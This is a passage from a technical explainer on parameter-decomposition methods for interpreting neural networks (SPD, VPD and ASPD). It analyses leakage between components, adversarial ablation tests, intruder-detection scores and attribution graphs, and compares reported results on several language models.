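| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Output error under random masks | no |
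| Importance | 0.0002 | How many subcomponents are necessary | no |
| Frequency | 0.0001 | How often each subcomponent is necessary | yes |
| Remainder size | 10,000,000 | Average squared weight in the remainder | no |

A remainder, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the Δ-component (delta), makes each matrix's components sum exactly to the original matrix. It can have any rank, so it could hide a large part of the computation. To prevent this, VPD fixes the remainder's importance at zero. Training then ablates it by varying amounts on every input, and any mechanism left in it raises the output error. As a further safeguard, VPD penalizes the remainder's size.

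Both reconstruction losses use SPD's masks, m = g + (1 − g)r. The stochastic loss draws r at random, as SPD does. For the adversarial loss, a second optimizer adjusts r by gradient ascent to increase the output error. Since r stays between 0 and 1, the optimizer can only move each mask between the component's importance value g and 1.

Choosing r in this way exposes components that cancel each other. Suppose two components have opposite effects on the output, each of size d, and the predictor marks both as unnecessary. Random masks give an average squared error of d²/6, while the worst choice, keeping one and removing the other, gives d². Random masks are a reasonable test for a single pair. But with 100 such pairs affecting the same output, random errors mostly cancel, and the average squared error is about 17 d². An optimizer can raise the squared error to 10,000 d² by keeping only the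 component in each pair that pushes the output in one shared direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training without the adversarial loss produced decompositions in which the worst masks made the output worse than random.

The same change helps against leaks spread thinly across many components, as in the earlier example where ten components each held 2 percent of one function's weights. If the predictor marks all ten as unnecessary, gradient ascent can find masks that remove them all at once, which random sampling almost never does.

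Masking can also expose narrow components that a method has invented. Take the five pieces w_c w_cᵀ from the earlier example, which add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix in the pentagon model. Suppose a decomposition keeps them at full size and marks only the piece for the active feature as necessary. A remainder of −1.5 times the identity makes the total exact, and the necessary piece alone passes its own feature through correctly. But keeping or removing any combination of the other four pieces and the remainder must also leave the output unchanged. If feature 1 is present, keeping all five pieces and removing the remainder makes the signal 2.5 times too large. Keeping only the necessary piece and the remainder reverses the signal and halves it. Random masks already reveal this fault, and adversarial masks penalize it more heavily.

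Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether VPD invents components by varying how many subcomponents it could use, from half to four times the number in their main decomposition of a language model. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. If VPD could improve its score by inventing ever narrower components, we would expect it to use more when more were available.

None of this separates a rank-one mixture. The component u(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ has an importance of 1 whenever either feature is present, so no mask can change it on those inputs. When neither feature is present, it outputs zero and does not affect the reconstruction. Neither reconstruction loss therefore penalizes the merged component.

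Adversarial training may even favor merging the computations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that requiring two unneeded rank-one pieces to be harmless separately is stricter than requiring the pair to be harmless as a single component, because separate pieces can have different masks. The same holds for a rank-one mixture, since merging two components leaves the adversarial optimizer with one mask value to adjust instead of two on inputs that need neither.

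### Limiting the worst case

An optimizer that can freely choose which circuits to remove would reject some good decompositions. In a network with superposition, many inactive circuits each add a little noise to the output. If 100 circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. Removing only the circuits with negative contributions raises the total to about 0.5, although no single circuit is important.

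Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalize masks that do harm on many inputs, because a person who edits a model applies the same edit to every input. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimizer choose one value of r per subcomponent for all the texts in a batch. In training, they use a method that takes less compute. Each place in the batch has its own values, which carry over from one batch to the next and change by only three steps at a time. Because the text in each place keeps changing, the values cannot adapt closely to any one text.

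Even so, the finished decomposition's error under adversarial masks grows rapidly as the optimizer searching for those masks takes more steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not know how much robustness is necessary.

### Evidence for the new losses

Bushnaq and colleagues trained one decomposition with the adversarial loss and one without it, keeping the rest of the configuration the same, and measured how well each predicted text at different values of r. The adversarial loss improved the predictions most at small values of r, where the masks remove most of what the predictor labels unnecessary. This suggests that the decomposition trained without it had labeled some subcomponents unnecessary even though they still contributed to the output. The comparison measures prediction error but does not include a count of mixed components.

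The frequency penalty has no comparable test. The published training runs include the control without the adversarial loss, runs with other random seeds and runs with more or fewer subcomponents, but none without the frequency penalty. The evidence consists of the argument from the formula and the experience of Bushnaq and colleagues, who write in their training advice that too small a weight on the penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated roles. They do not quantify this effect. They recommend lowering the importance penalty when the frequency penalty is raised, because a heavier frequency penalty also makes the decomposition sparser overall. A fair test would therefore have to compare decompositions with a similar number of necessary subcomponents per token.

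The ping-pong network would be a good place to start, because its 64 circuits are known exactly. One could run VPD on it with and without the frequency penalty and see whether it returns eight components, 64, or something in between. Bushnaq and colleagues reason about what the losses would do on this network but report no run on it.

In the language model decomposition trained with the penalty, some subcomponents still respond differently to the two signs. Another language model wrote short labels for the subcomponents, and its instructions included a note that positive and negative activations may correspond to two distinct roles. One subcomponent in an attention layer is labeled as distinguishing function words (positive) from content words (negative). It may carry out a single computation that tells the two groups apart, or it may be a mixture that the penalty failed to separate. To decide,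 one would have to look for a split whose halves can be ablated separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that the penalty is the best choice, although they found that it worked well enough in practice. They describe the rank limit and the frequency penalty as only one possible set of proxies for computational simplicity, and expect that rank may fail to measure simplicity in ways they have not yet identified. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input may not be a short description of what the network does with them, because that also depends on the nonlinearities. Finding a general measure of how simple a component's computation is remains an open problem.

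## Checking components in language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so researchers cannot check its components against them. They rely on indirect tests, most of which examine when a component fires or what ablating it does. Suppose a component for French text also holds weights that the network needs for program code. If the importance predictor marks the component as needed on code, the leak appears in the list of texts on which the component fires. If the predictor does not mark it, the list does not show the leak, and only ablating the component on code reveals it.

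### SPD on small transformers

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith began with a transformer whose task they had designed, so they knew roughly what circuit to expect. The input is a series of random tokens in which a special token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the first occurrence. The model has two attention layers, which move information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, and copies values from the positions whose keys match its query. The first layer has to record which token follows the special one, and the second has to find that token and copy it to the end, a two-step circuit called an induction head.

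SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each of the six matrices. It used one in each of five matrices and eleven in the second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the copied token. Christensen and Riggs Smith think one direction is too few to tell 128 possible tokens apart. With eleven subcomponents for 128 tokens, each must be used for many tokens, so this sharing is not leakage in itself. But only about five are active for any one token, so the network doesn't always use all eleven together, and another split of the matrix might be cleaner.

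The other subcomponents were active mostly where expected. One exception was the first layer's key subcomponent, which was also active at about 18 percent of unrelated positions. This activity may be necessary, because attention compares the keys of all positions. Although the decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, its attention pattern in the first layer had a divergence of 0.385 from the original's, compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

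Christensen and Riggs Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this work as an application of SPD to a single layer, and its main findings concern the first MLP layer. In that layer, two subcomponents fired only on parts of Bryant's name and one fired only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport.

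A clean firing pattern on two sentences is weak evidence that a subcomponent is specific. A subcomponent that also helped with tennis or physics would look just as specific, because neither topic appears in those sentences. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore checked how suppressing these directions affected the model on 100 other factual sentences.

They describe a further danger of using so little data. Two sentences leave most of the network unused, so training can write new computation into the unused parts and use it to produce the right output. They often saw one layer, usually the last, keep more subcomponents active than it needed so that the other layers could have almost none. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers with their decomposed versions at each step, so any new computation had to work alongside the original layers. This fault differs from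 leakage because the extra weights belong to no mechanism of the original network, but lists of firings would not reveal it either.

### VPD on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model that they had trained themselves. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and activations. They did not decompose the embeddings, but split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed alive, and each token uses 205 on average, or between eight and nine per matrix.

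Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it keeps only some of its subcomponents, to see how much of the model's behavior these 205 account for. A lower loss means better predictions. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder, which is the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't capture.

| What the model keeps | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 |
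| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the only comparable published figure is about 10 percent, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

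For leakage, the important comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Removing all the subcomponents with zero importance raises the loss by 0.22, so the roughly 9,800 live subcomponents that the predictor marks as unnecessary on each token together still help reduce the loss. The average loss does not show whether this effect is only slight interference spread over thousands of them or includes a smaller number of real leaks.

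### Intruder detection

The most common test of firing patterns is intruder detection. Researchers show a language model several texts on which a component fires and one on which it does not, and ask it to pick out the one that does not belong, called the intruder. If the component fires on a single recognizable kind of text, the intruder should be easy to spot. With five texts in total, random guessing is correct 20 percent of the time.

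Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's subcomponents with transcoders, which imitate a layer using many units, only a few of which are active at once. VPD scored much lower when they counted a subcomponent as active at any importance above zero than when they counted only values above 0.1. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD was competitive with transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

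To see how well this test detects a secondary feature, suppose that a component fires equally often on French text and on program code, and that the judge always recognizes both. The judge sees four texts on which the component fires and one intruder. The four texts are all of the same kind with probability 1/8 and split two to two with probability 3/8. In both cases the judge finds the intruder, because it is the only text without a match. The remaining half of the time, the texts split three to one, and the judge has to guess between the lone text and the intruder. The expected score is therefore 75 percent, even though the component is as mixed as one with two features can be. If the secondary feature accounts for only a tenth of the firings, the expected score rises to 85 percent.

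A high score therefore rules out components that fire on many unrelated things, but not components with two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one possible case, an attention subcomponent in layer 2 that is active inside angle brackets and on what appear to be chat messages, especially at their line breaks. It may detect something common to both kinds of text, or it may contain two mechanisms.

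The test also depends on what the judge can recognize in the text. Two query subcomponents in layer 1 fire mostly on the tokens just after the first token of a sequence. The automatic labeling system missed this pattern, and a judge who sees only excerpts could miss it too. A component with a single function can therefore score low because that function is hard to recognize.

### Whether the weak firings are noise

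Bushnaq and colleagues call importances below 0.1 noise and use the table above to justify dropping them. Keeping only the subcomponents with importances above 0.1 gives a loss of 2.95, compared with 2.94 for keeping all those above zero, so the ones below 0.1 contribute very little to the predictions.

This is good evidence that the weakly firing subcomponents do little on average, but weaker evidence that no individual firing matters. An average increase of 0.01 could come from an increase of 1 on one token in a hundred and none elsewhere. The comparison also tests only one combination of ablations, removing all the weakly firing subcomponents together, so it would miss effects that cancel each other out.

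An importance threshold of 0.1 can hide small leaks, which are hard to distinguish from the predictor's errors, but it would not hide large ones. In the invented example with P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂, P₁ holds only 30 percent of feature 2's mechanism, but ablating it lowers feature 2's output from 0.69 to 0.18, because the model applies W twice and then subtracts a bias. The importance of P₁ for feature 2 should therefore be close to 1, far above the threshold.

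VPD's importance penalty is a reason not to dismiss the weak firings too quickly. Bushnaq and colleagues lower its exponent p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so by the end an importance of 0.05 incurs 30 percent of the penalty for an importance of 1. Values penalized this heavily should persist only if they reduce the output error, or if the predictor cannot tell those tokens from others on which the network needs the subcomponent. Values that reduce the error would reflect a small leak or a weak use of the component's own mechanism, while those that persist because the predictor cannot tell the tokens apart would be false marking.

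The rise in the intruder score shows that the weak firings do not resemble the strong ones, but this would be true whether they were random errors or a coherent second feature. A better test would apply intruder detection to the weak firings alone. The score should be near 20 percent if they are random errors and well above that if they come from a second feature. One could then ablate the subcomponent on just the tokens where it fires weakly to see whether the output changes.

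### Ablations chosen to do harm

An adversarial test checks for leaks that the predictor has not marked. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial optimizer on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using the same settings for every text. They measured how far the ablated model's predictions diverged from the original model's, where zero means identical predictions.

| Optimization steps | Divergence |
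|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary of 50,277 the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore far worse than this uniform model, even though the optimizer has changed only what the predictor marked as at least partly unnecessary. After 20 steps, the ablated model's text is not yet complete nonsense.

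Bushnaq and colleagues want some robustness because it lets them combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second. If unneeded subcomponents are harmless, the two sets together should explain both texts, and one could build up an account of the whole model this way. They do not ask for full robustness, mainly because an optimizer can add up the slight interference from many inactive circuits. In their view, such circuits play a small part in the computation, but listing them all would make the description much longer and improve its predictions in very few cases. They propose requiring robustness to the ablations a person would realistically make, on the data where they would make them. They also suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

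Their defense only partly fits the results. Interference that varies from text to text should mostly average out when the same masks apply to more than 65,000 tokens. A divergence of 25 over such a batch is more likely to come from subcomponents that push the output in a similar direction on many texts. These could be leaks, or small constant effects that are harmless until someone removes hundreds of them on one side.

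The reported divergences cover the whole batch and do not show which subcomponents are responsible. One could find them by restoring the ablated subcomponents one at a time and noting which texts' predictions recover. If predictions about code recovered after restoring a subcomponent that fires only on French, code would be a secondary feature of that subcomponent. The test would miss a leaky component when the predictor correctly gives it an importance of 1 on its secondary feature, because the optimizer cannot ablate it there and the leak causes no error.

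### More subcomponents and other seeds

In the test for feature splitting by Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD kept between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents alive whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main decomposition. Neither the sparsity nor the quality of the reconstruction changed much. By comparison, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all of them in both cases. (The main decomposition has about 10,000 live subcomponents, so these runs probably differed from it in their settings or in how strictly they counted.)

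This is convincing evidence against splitting, but it has little bearing on leakage, because a decomposition that merged the same thousand pairs of mechanisms at every size would give an equally flat line. The result does make a shortage of subcomponents a less likely cause of mixing, since VPD at half size used only about a third of the more than 19,000 available.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the geometry of decompositions trained from different random seeds. In general, agreement between seeds is evidence against accidental mixtures. If P₁ held 30 percent of feature 2's mechanism only because of the seed, a run with another seed would probably put a different share in P₁, or put it in a different component. But mixtures that the losses do nothing to prevent could recur with every seed. In the ping-pong network, for example, the importance penalty alone does not push VPD to split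 eight merged components into the 64 circuits, whatever the seed.

Disagreement between runs with different seeds would be ambiguous as well. The ping-pong circuits can merge by rows or by columns, so two runs could return different mixtures. They could also differ without any leakage, because a shared block such as the inserted identity matrix has no preferred directions and each run may divide it differently. One would have to group the pieces of each block before comparing runs.

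### Components tied to activation features

ASPD uses activations to guide the decomposition. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine which of the many possible decompositions is right, and that the features in the activations can narrow the choice.

Ideally, they would remove each feature in turn and measure how much the use of each component changes, or remove each component and measure how much each feature changes, and then train for as few such links as possible. With 24,576 features and as many components, this would mean about 600 million tests at every training step. ASPD replaces them with a structural link. An encoder reads the activations and produces a list of numbers, most of them zero. Entry c of the list does two things:

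- It is the strength of activation feature c, and a decoder has to rebuild the activations from all the entries.
- It switches component c on if it is above zero and off otherwise.

The components are rank-one, as in SPD and VPD, and the outputs of the active components must sum to the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues keep an average of 32 components active per token. For most matrices, the encoder takes as input the activations that enter the attention layer or the MLP. For an attention layer's output matrix, it takes the activations after the layer, so the link there concerns a component's output.

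The link guarantees that component c is on exactly when feature c is active, but the component's weights may still act on other features. Suppose that in the toy model of superposition, the component for feature 1 reads along e₁ + 0.3 e₂ and writes along w₁. When feature 2 appears without feature 1, the component is off and the reconstruction is unaffected. An error arises only when both features are present, as they are in one in twenty of the inputs with feature 1. But subtracting the component from the real matrix changes the output for every input with feature 2, because the subtraction applies whether or not feature 1 is active.

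VPD's random ablations would penalize such a component whenever feature 2 appeared alone. ASPD has no loss of this kind. Cao and colleagues tried adding one to PD Transcoder, a closely related method in which they reinterpret a transcoder as a parameter decomposition. With the added loss, PD Transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. They left the ablation loss out of ASPD, although they still think it could make components easier to edit independently. The scores may have dropped because the components with coherent firing patterns were not harmless when switched off, and training them to be harmless destroyed the patterns. The loss may also have simply been a poor fit for this architecture.

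### Scores on three larger models

Cao and colleagues used three measures to test the methods on one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B.

The intruder score comes from ten trials on each of 200 components, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The overlap score compares every pair among 500 components. For each pair, it takes the number of distinct tokens on which both components fire and divides it by the number on which at least one fires. The score is the average over all pairs, so 0 means that no two components fire on the same token.

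The third measure, the matching score, measures how well the texts on which a component fires match what the component writes. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each component affects most. The judge compared texts on which the component fires with texts on which that feature is active, and gave 3 points if their meanings were similar, 2 if it was uncertain and 1 if they were different. They subtracted the average for random pairs, so 0 means no better than chance. In the table, "VPD + local" is VPD with an added loss for reproducing the matrix's own output.

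| Model and measure | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD | VPD + local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: intruder | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 small: overlap | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 small: matching | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B: intruder | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B: overlap | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B: matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
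| Qwen-3-8B: intruder | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3-8B: overlap | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3-8B: matching | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

ASPD's components are clearly more coherent than VPD's in these tests, and on the two larger models VPD's intruder score is at or near chance. The scores show that ASPD's components are far from random. But they cannot show that each component handles only one feature, because every intruder score in the table is below 0.75, the score a perfect judge would give to components split evenly between two features.

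Overlap is even less sensitive to leakage. 500 components form 124,750 pairs, so a single leak that made two components fire on the same tokens would barely change the average. A full merger that leaves nothing behind in a second component would not raise the average at all. An overlap of 0.44 does indicate a general failure, in which typical components fire on many of the same tokens.

The matching score comes closest to testing for secondary features because it examines what a component writes. A component that fired on French but mostly wrote information about code would score badly. But Cao and colleagues compare only the feature that each component affects most, and a secondary feature would usually rank second or lower. Repeating the comparison for the next few features would test for leakage much better. A low score does not always indicate a fault, since some mechanisms turn one kind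 of information into another. A component that fires on an athlete's name and writes the name of a sport is working correctly, but a judge might still call the two meanings different.

All three measures use a component's contribution only when its switch is on, so none of them would detect the component in the example above that also reads feature 2.

### Two verdicts on VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD's subcomponents are highly interpretable, while Cao and colleagues, who tested different things, find them uninterpretable in larger models.

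| | VPD's developers | ASPD's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Their own, with four layers and 67 million parameters | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B |
| Matrices decomposed | All 24 together | One per model |
| Subcomponents used per token in each matrix | 8.5 on average | Target of 32, not enforced for plain VPD |
| Importance predictor | 8 transformer blocks of width 2,048 | 4 blocks of width 512 for GPT-2 small; 5 of width 1,024 for the others |
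| Weight of the importance penalty | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Intruder text | One on which the subcomponent does not fire | One on which another component fires |

On GPT-2 small, the results are closer when weak firings are excluded. Cao and colleagues repeated their test counting only importances above 0.1 as firings, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend. VPD's score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as PD Transcoder's 0.54 but still below ASPD's 0.68. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that VPD is competitive with transcoders once weak firings are excluded.

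The same change hardly helped on the larger models, where VPD reached 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.26 on Qwen-3-8B. Weak firings therefore do not explain the failure there. Insufficient sparsity is also an unlikely explanation. VPD often learned components that fired very frequently, so Cao and colleagues ran a version that adjusted the penalty during training to reach the target sparsity. That version's intruder score on Qwen-3-8B was 0.20, compared with 0.22 without the adjustment.

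Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's weaker results to its training signal. VPD evaluates an ablation by its effect on the final output, so a change to one matrix in layer 13 has to pass through every later layer before it affects the loss. Their results give this explanation some support. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the local loss and dropping the weak firings raised VPD's intruder score to 0.38 and lowered its overlap to 0.04. On Qwen-3-8B, the same changes raised the intruder score to 0.34. Both intruder scores are still well below ASPD's.

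Other differences could also have hurt VPD's results. Cao and colleagues followed the published procedure, but they were running a competitor's method, with smaller importance predictors and the same loss weights for all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues were in a similar position when they trained the transcoders for their own comparison. The choice of intruder text matters too. VPD's components fire on many of the same tokens on Gemma-2-2B, so the tested component may also fire on an intruder chosen because another component fires on it, leaving the judge no odd one out to find. The score of 0.20 and the overlap of 0.44 may therefore reflect the same problem and should not count as independent evidence.

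The effect of depth is also hard to separate from the effects of model size and matrix type. VPD did best on a matrix from the first layer of the smallest model, while the other two matrices came from deep inside larger models and were of different types. Running VPD on a single matrix of the four-layer model, and on matrices from several depths of GPT-2 small, would show whether depth alone can make it fail.

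## What a mixed component does to labels, circuits and weight edits

Once researchers have a decomposition, they label its components, trace how the components influence one another, and edit the model by changing them. A component that serves two features can cause errors in all three tasks. How easily researchers notice these errors depends on whether the importance predictor marks the component as necessary for the second feature.

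### Labels

An automatic label summarizes texts on which a component is active, so it depends on which texts the labeling model receives. A simple choice is the texts with the strongest activations. In the running example, P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂ and feature values range from 0 to 1, so P₁ writes a vector of length at most 0.3 for feature 2, and a longer one for feature 1 whenever feature 1's value is above 0.3. The strongest examples would therefore all contain feature 1, and the label would leave out feature 2.

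In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues sample the examples at random instead. For each subcomponent, they take up to 30 positions where its importance exceeds 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on either side. They give these to another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, along with tables of the tokens most closely associated with the subcomponent, and ask for an eight-word label. The network needs P₁ about equally often for each feature, so about half of its random examples would contain feature 2.

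This procedure can still miss rarer secondary features. If a secondary feature accounts for 10 percent of the firings, a sample of 30 contains three such examples on average, and about 4 percent of samples contain none. If it accounts for 2 percent, more than half of samples contain none. Even when a few examples do appear, an eight-word label may be too short to mention them. A leak whose importance stays below 0.1 never enters the sample.

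When Bushnaq and colleagues inspected subcomponents by hand, they found several labels that were incomplete or slightly wrong. For the query subcomponents that fire just after the first token, the problem lies in the labeling, because a position in the sequence is a single coherent pattern. The label of an MLP subcomponent in layer 2 leaves out that the subcomponent is needed when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. A value subcomponent in layer 3 is labeled as active in mathematical formulas, but it is also slightly active outside them, on words such as "Appendix" and "proof". The label of an attention output subcomponent in layer 1 lists names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues thought this subcomponent might instead fire between an opening and a closing delimiter, but they could not tell which delimiters.

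None of these cases has been shown to be a leak. Firing on "Appendix" could be a broader form of the same function, and a subcomponent whose label lists four kinds of text could have several functions or just one that the label describes poorly. To find out, one would have to ablate the subcomponent separately on each kind of text and compare which predictions change.

### A pronoun traced through the network

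After "The princess lost", the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They studied this prediction with an attribution graph. Its nodes are subcomponents at particular positions in the text, and its links estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another. They built the graph in three steps:

1. They started with all the subcomponents that the predictor marks as necessary on the prompt. Most prompts have hundreds.
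2. They trained new importance values for this prompt alone, penalizing importance while requiring the masked model to keep predicting "her" after "lost". They used both random and adversarial masks and left the subcomponents themselves unchanged.
3. For the subcomponents that remained, they calculated the attribution from each source s to each target t:

   attribution = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s

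Here a is a subcomponent's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to its input, and g_s is the importance of the source s. The star means that the gradient is blocked from passing through any other subcomponent, so the result estimates only the direct influence of s on t.

The graph has 150 subcomponents, and two paths contribute most to "her". The first carries the information that a princess is female. It runs from "princess" through two MLP subcomponents in layer 0 to the attention in layer 3, which copies the information to the position of "lost". Ablating the last subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second path starts at the verb "lost" and runs through the MLP in layer 2, where it raises the probability of a pronoun.

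Both paths contain a subcomponent with more than one apparent role. The first path passes through a subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues describe as apparently polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. It is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. The second path ends in the layer 2 subcomponent whose label does not mention pronouns.

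The attributions on this prompt do not depend on the labels, and nothing in the sentence is scientific, so it is reasonable to interpret the first path as carrying "female". But if the same subcomponent appeared in a graph for a physics abstract, reusing the label "female" could wrongly suggest that the model was using gender there. Bushnaq and colleagues do not test whether the subcomponent's two roles belong to separate mechanisms.

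### Links that combine two features

A rank-one subcomponent reduces its input to a single number, its activation. Suppose that a subcomponent M is used for feature 1 when its activation is positive and for feature 2 when it is negative. Subcomponents A₁ and A₂ supply the two features, and B₁ and B₂ use them. A graph averaged over many texts links both A₁ and A₂ to M, and M to both B₁ and B₂, so it seems to contain four paths, including one from A₁ through M to B₂. If the features never occur together, the network uses only the paths from A₁ to B₁ and from A₂ to B₂.

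Averaging can also hide a link. Bushnaq and colleagues sum signed attributions over the dataset. If M raises a target's activation on texts with feature 1 and lowers it on texts with feature 2, the sum may be close to zero even though both influences are strong. They also calculate a version that ignores sign, which would reveal the link but not the feature behind it. Averaging separately over texts where M is positive and texts where it is negative would recover both the link and the feature.

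The attention score, which determines how much one position attends to another, is exactly a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. In layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one active on "it" and the other most active on "there" but also active on "here" and "it". Both pairs can therefore contribute when "is" attends back to "it". If we labeled the second key subcomponent "there", we could mistake its term in "it is raining" for evidence that the model had detected a phrase such as "there is". The overlap could be leakage between the two key subcomponents, or the network may have learned two overlapping detectors, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues interpret it.

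### Virtual weights

Even clean components can have misleading connections. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, so later components can read what any earlier component wrote. If the earlier component writes along u and the later one reads along v, the inner product u·v measures the connection between them. Researchers often call it a virtual weight because it is not an entry in any of the network's matrices. The interference that Shi and colleagues describe makes many virtual weights nonzero even though the network does not use those connections.

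In the running example, W writes the hidden vector and Wᵀ reads it. The part of Wᵀ that produces output 2 reads along w₂. The virtual weight from the clean component Z₁ to this part is w₁·w₂ = 0.31. This is pure interference, and the bias and the ReLU remove its effect when feature 1 is present alone. When feature 2 is present alone, at value 1, the leaky component P₁ writes 0.3 w₂, so the same part of Wᵀ receives 0.30 from it. The accidental overlap and the real leak therefore produce links of almost the same strength.

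Cao and colleagues combine the virtual weight with a measure of whether the two components are active together. Their score for the link from component 1 to component 2 is

average of (g₂ × e₁) × (u₁·v₂),

where e₁ is the strength with which component 1 writes and g₂ is 1 if component 2 is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose that each feature appears at value 1 on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, and that the reader of feature 2 is active only when feature 2 is present. If we apply the formula to the two rank-one parts of P₁ and add the results, we get the following contributions to the link:

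| Part of the link from P₁ to the reader of feature 2 | Without g₂ | With g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leak: P₁ carries feature 2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Interference: P₁ carries feature 1 | 0.0155 | 0.0008 |

Including g₂ removes most of the interference because the two features rarely occur together. It would remove little for features that usually occur together. VPD's graphs for single prompts have a similar safeguard, since they contain only subcomponents that the pruning marked as necessary on that prompt. The score still includes the leak, which is correct because part of feature 2's signal does pass through P₁, but it would be a mistake to interpret the link as a connection from feature 1.

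A high score is therefore only a reason to investigate a connection. Cao and colleagues use the scores to rank possible connections and then test selected ones, in part by changing the weights.

### Adding explanations together

A graph for one sentence explains very little of a language model. The wish to combine many such explanations is why Bushnaq and colleagues want unneeded components to be harmless in every combination. Let S₁ be the set of components that explains the output on input x₁, let S₂ be the set for x₂, and let f(x | S) be the output when the network keeps only the components in S. Adding the explanations requires that

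f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

The combined set contains some, but not all, of the components that x₁ does not need. Checking that all the unneeded components can be removed at once is therefore not enough.

Their counterexample is a lookup table with one invented component for every training text, like the specialist networks that Braun and colleagues wanted to exclude. Each text's component gives the right output on its own, but there is no reason to expect two of them to give the right output together.

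The balanced leak in the toy model shows the same failure. P₁, P₃, P₄ and P₅ each contain a small piece of column 2, and the pieces cancel when all four components are present. Suppose the predictor marks only P₁ as necessary for feature 1 and only P₂ for feature 2. Each explanation is correct alone. When feature 2 is in the input, P₂ by itself gives the correct output of 0.69. If we also keep P₁, its piece of column 2 is not cancelled, because P₃, P₄ and P₅ are missing. Output 2 then rises to 0.77, and output 1 is 0.26 although feature 1 is absent.

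The leak in the running example does not have this effect if the predictor marks it correctly. P₁ alone explains feature 1, and P₁ and P₂ together explain feature 2. Combining the two explanations gives the set P₁ and P₂, which produces the right output for both features. However, the explanation of feature 2 is longer than it needs to be, and the label "feature 1" on P₁ is misleading.

To test how much the requirement matters, Bushnaq and colleagues built a second graph for the princess sentence without training it on random or adversarial masks. It has only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main ones on the two paths described above. The table gives the probability of "her" when the model is masked according to each graph. The full model's probability is 0.586.

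| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" with more confidence than the whole model. But the small graph leaves out computations that matter, since an optimizer can destroy the prediction by changing only subcomponents classed as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six do not suppress paths that lead to other words. That explanation does not involve leakage, since a clean component that favors "his" would have the same effect. The larger graph's value of 0.443 shows that it is also incomplete.

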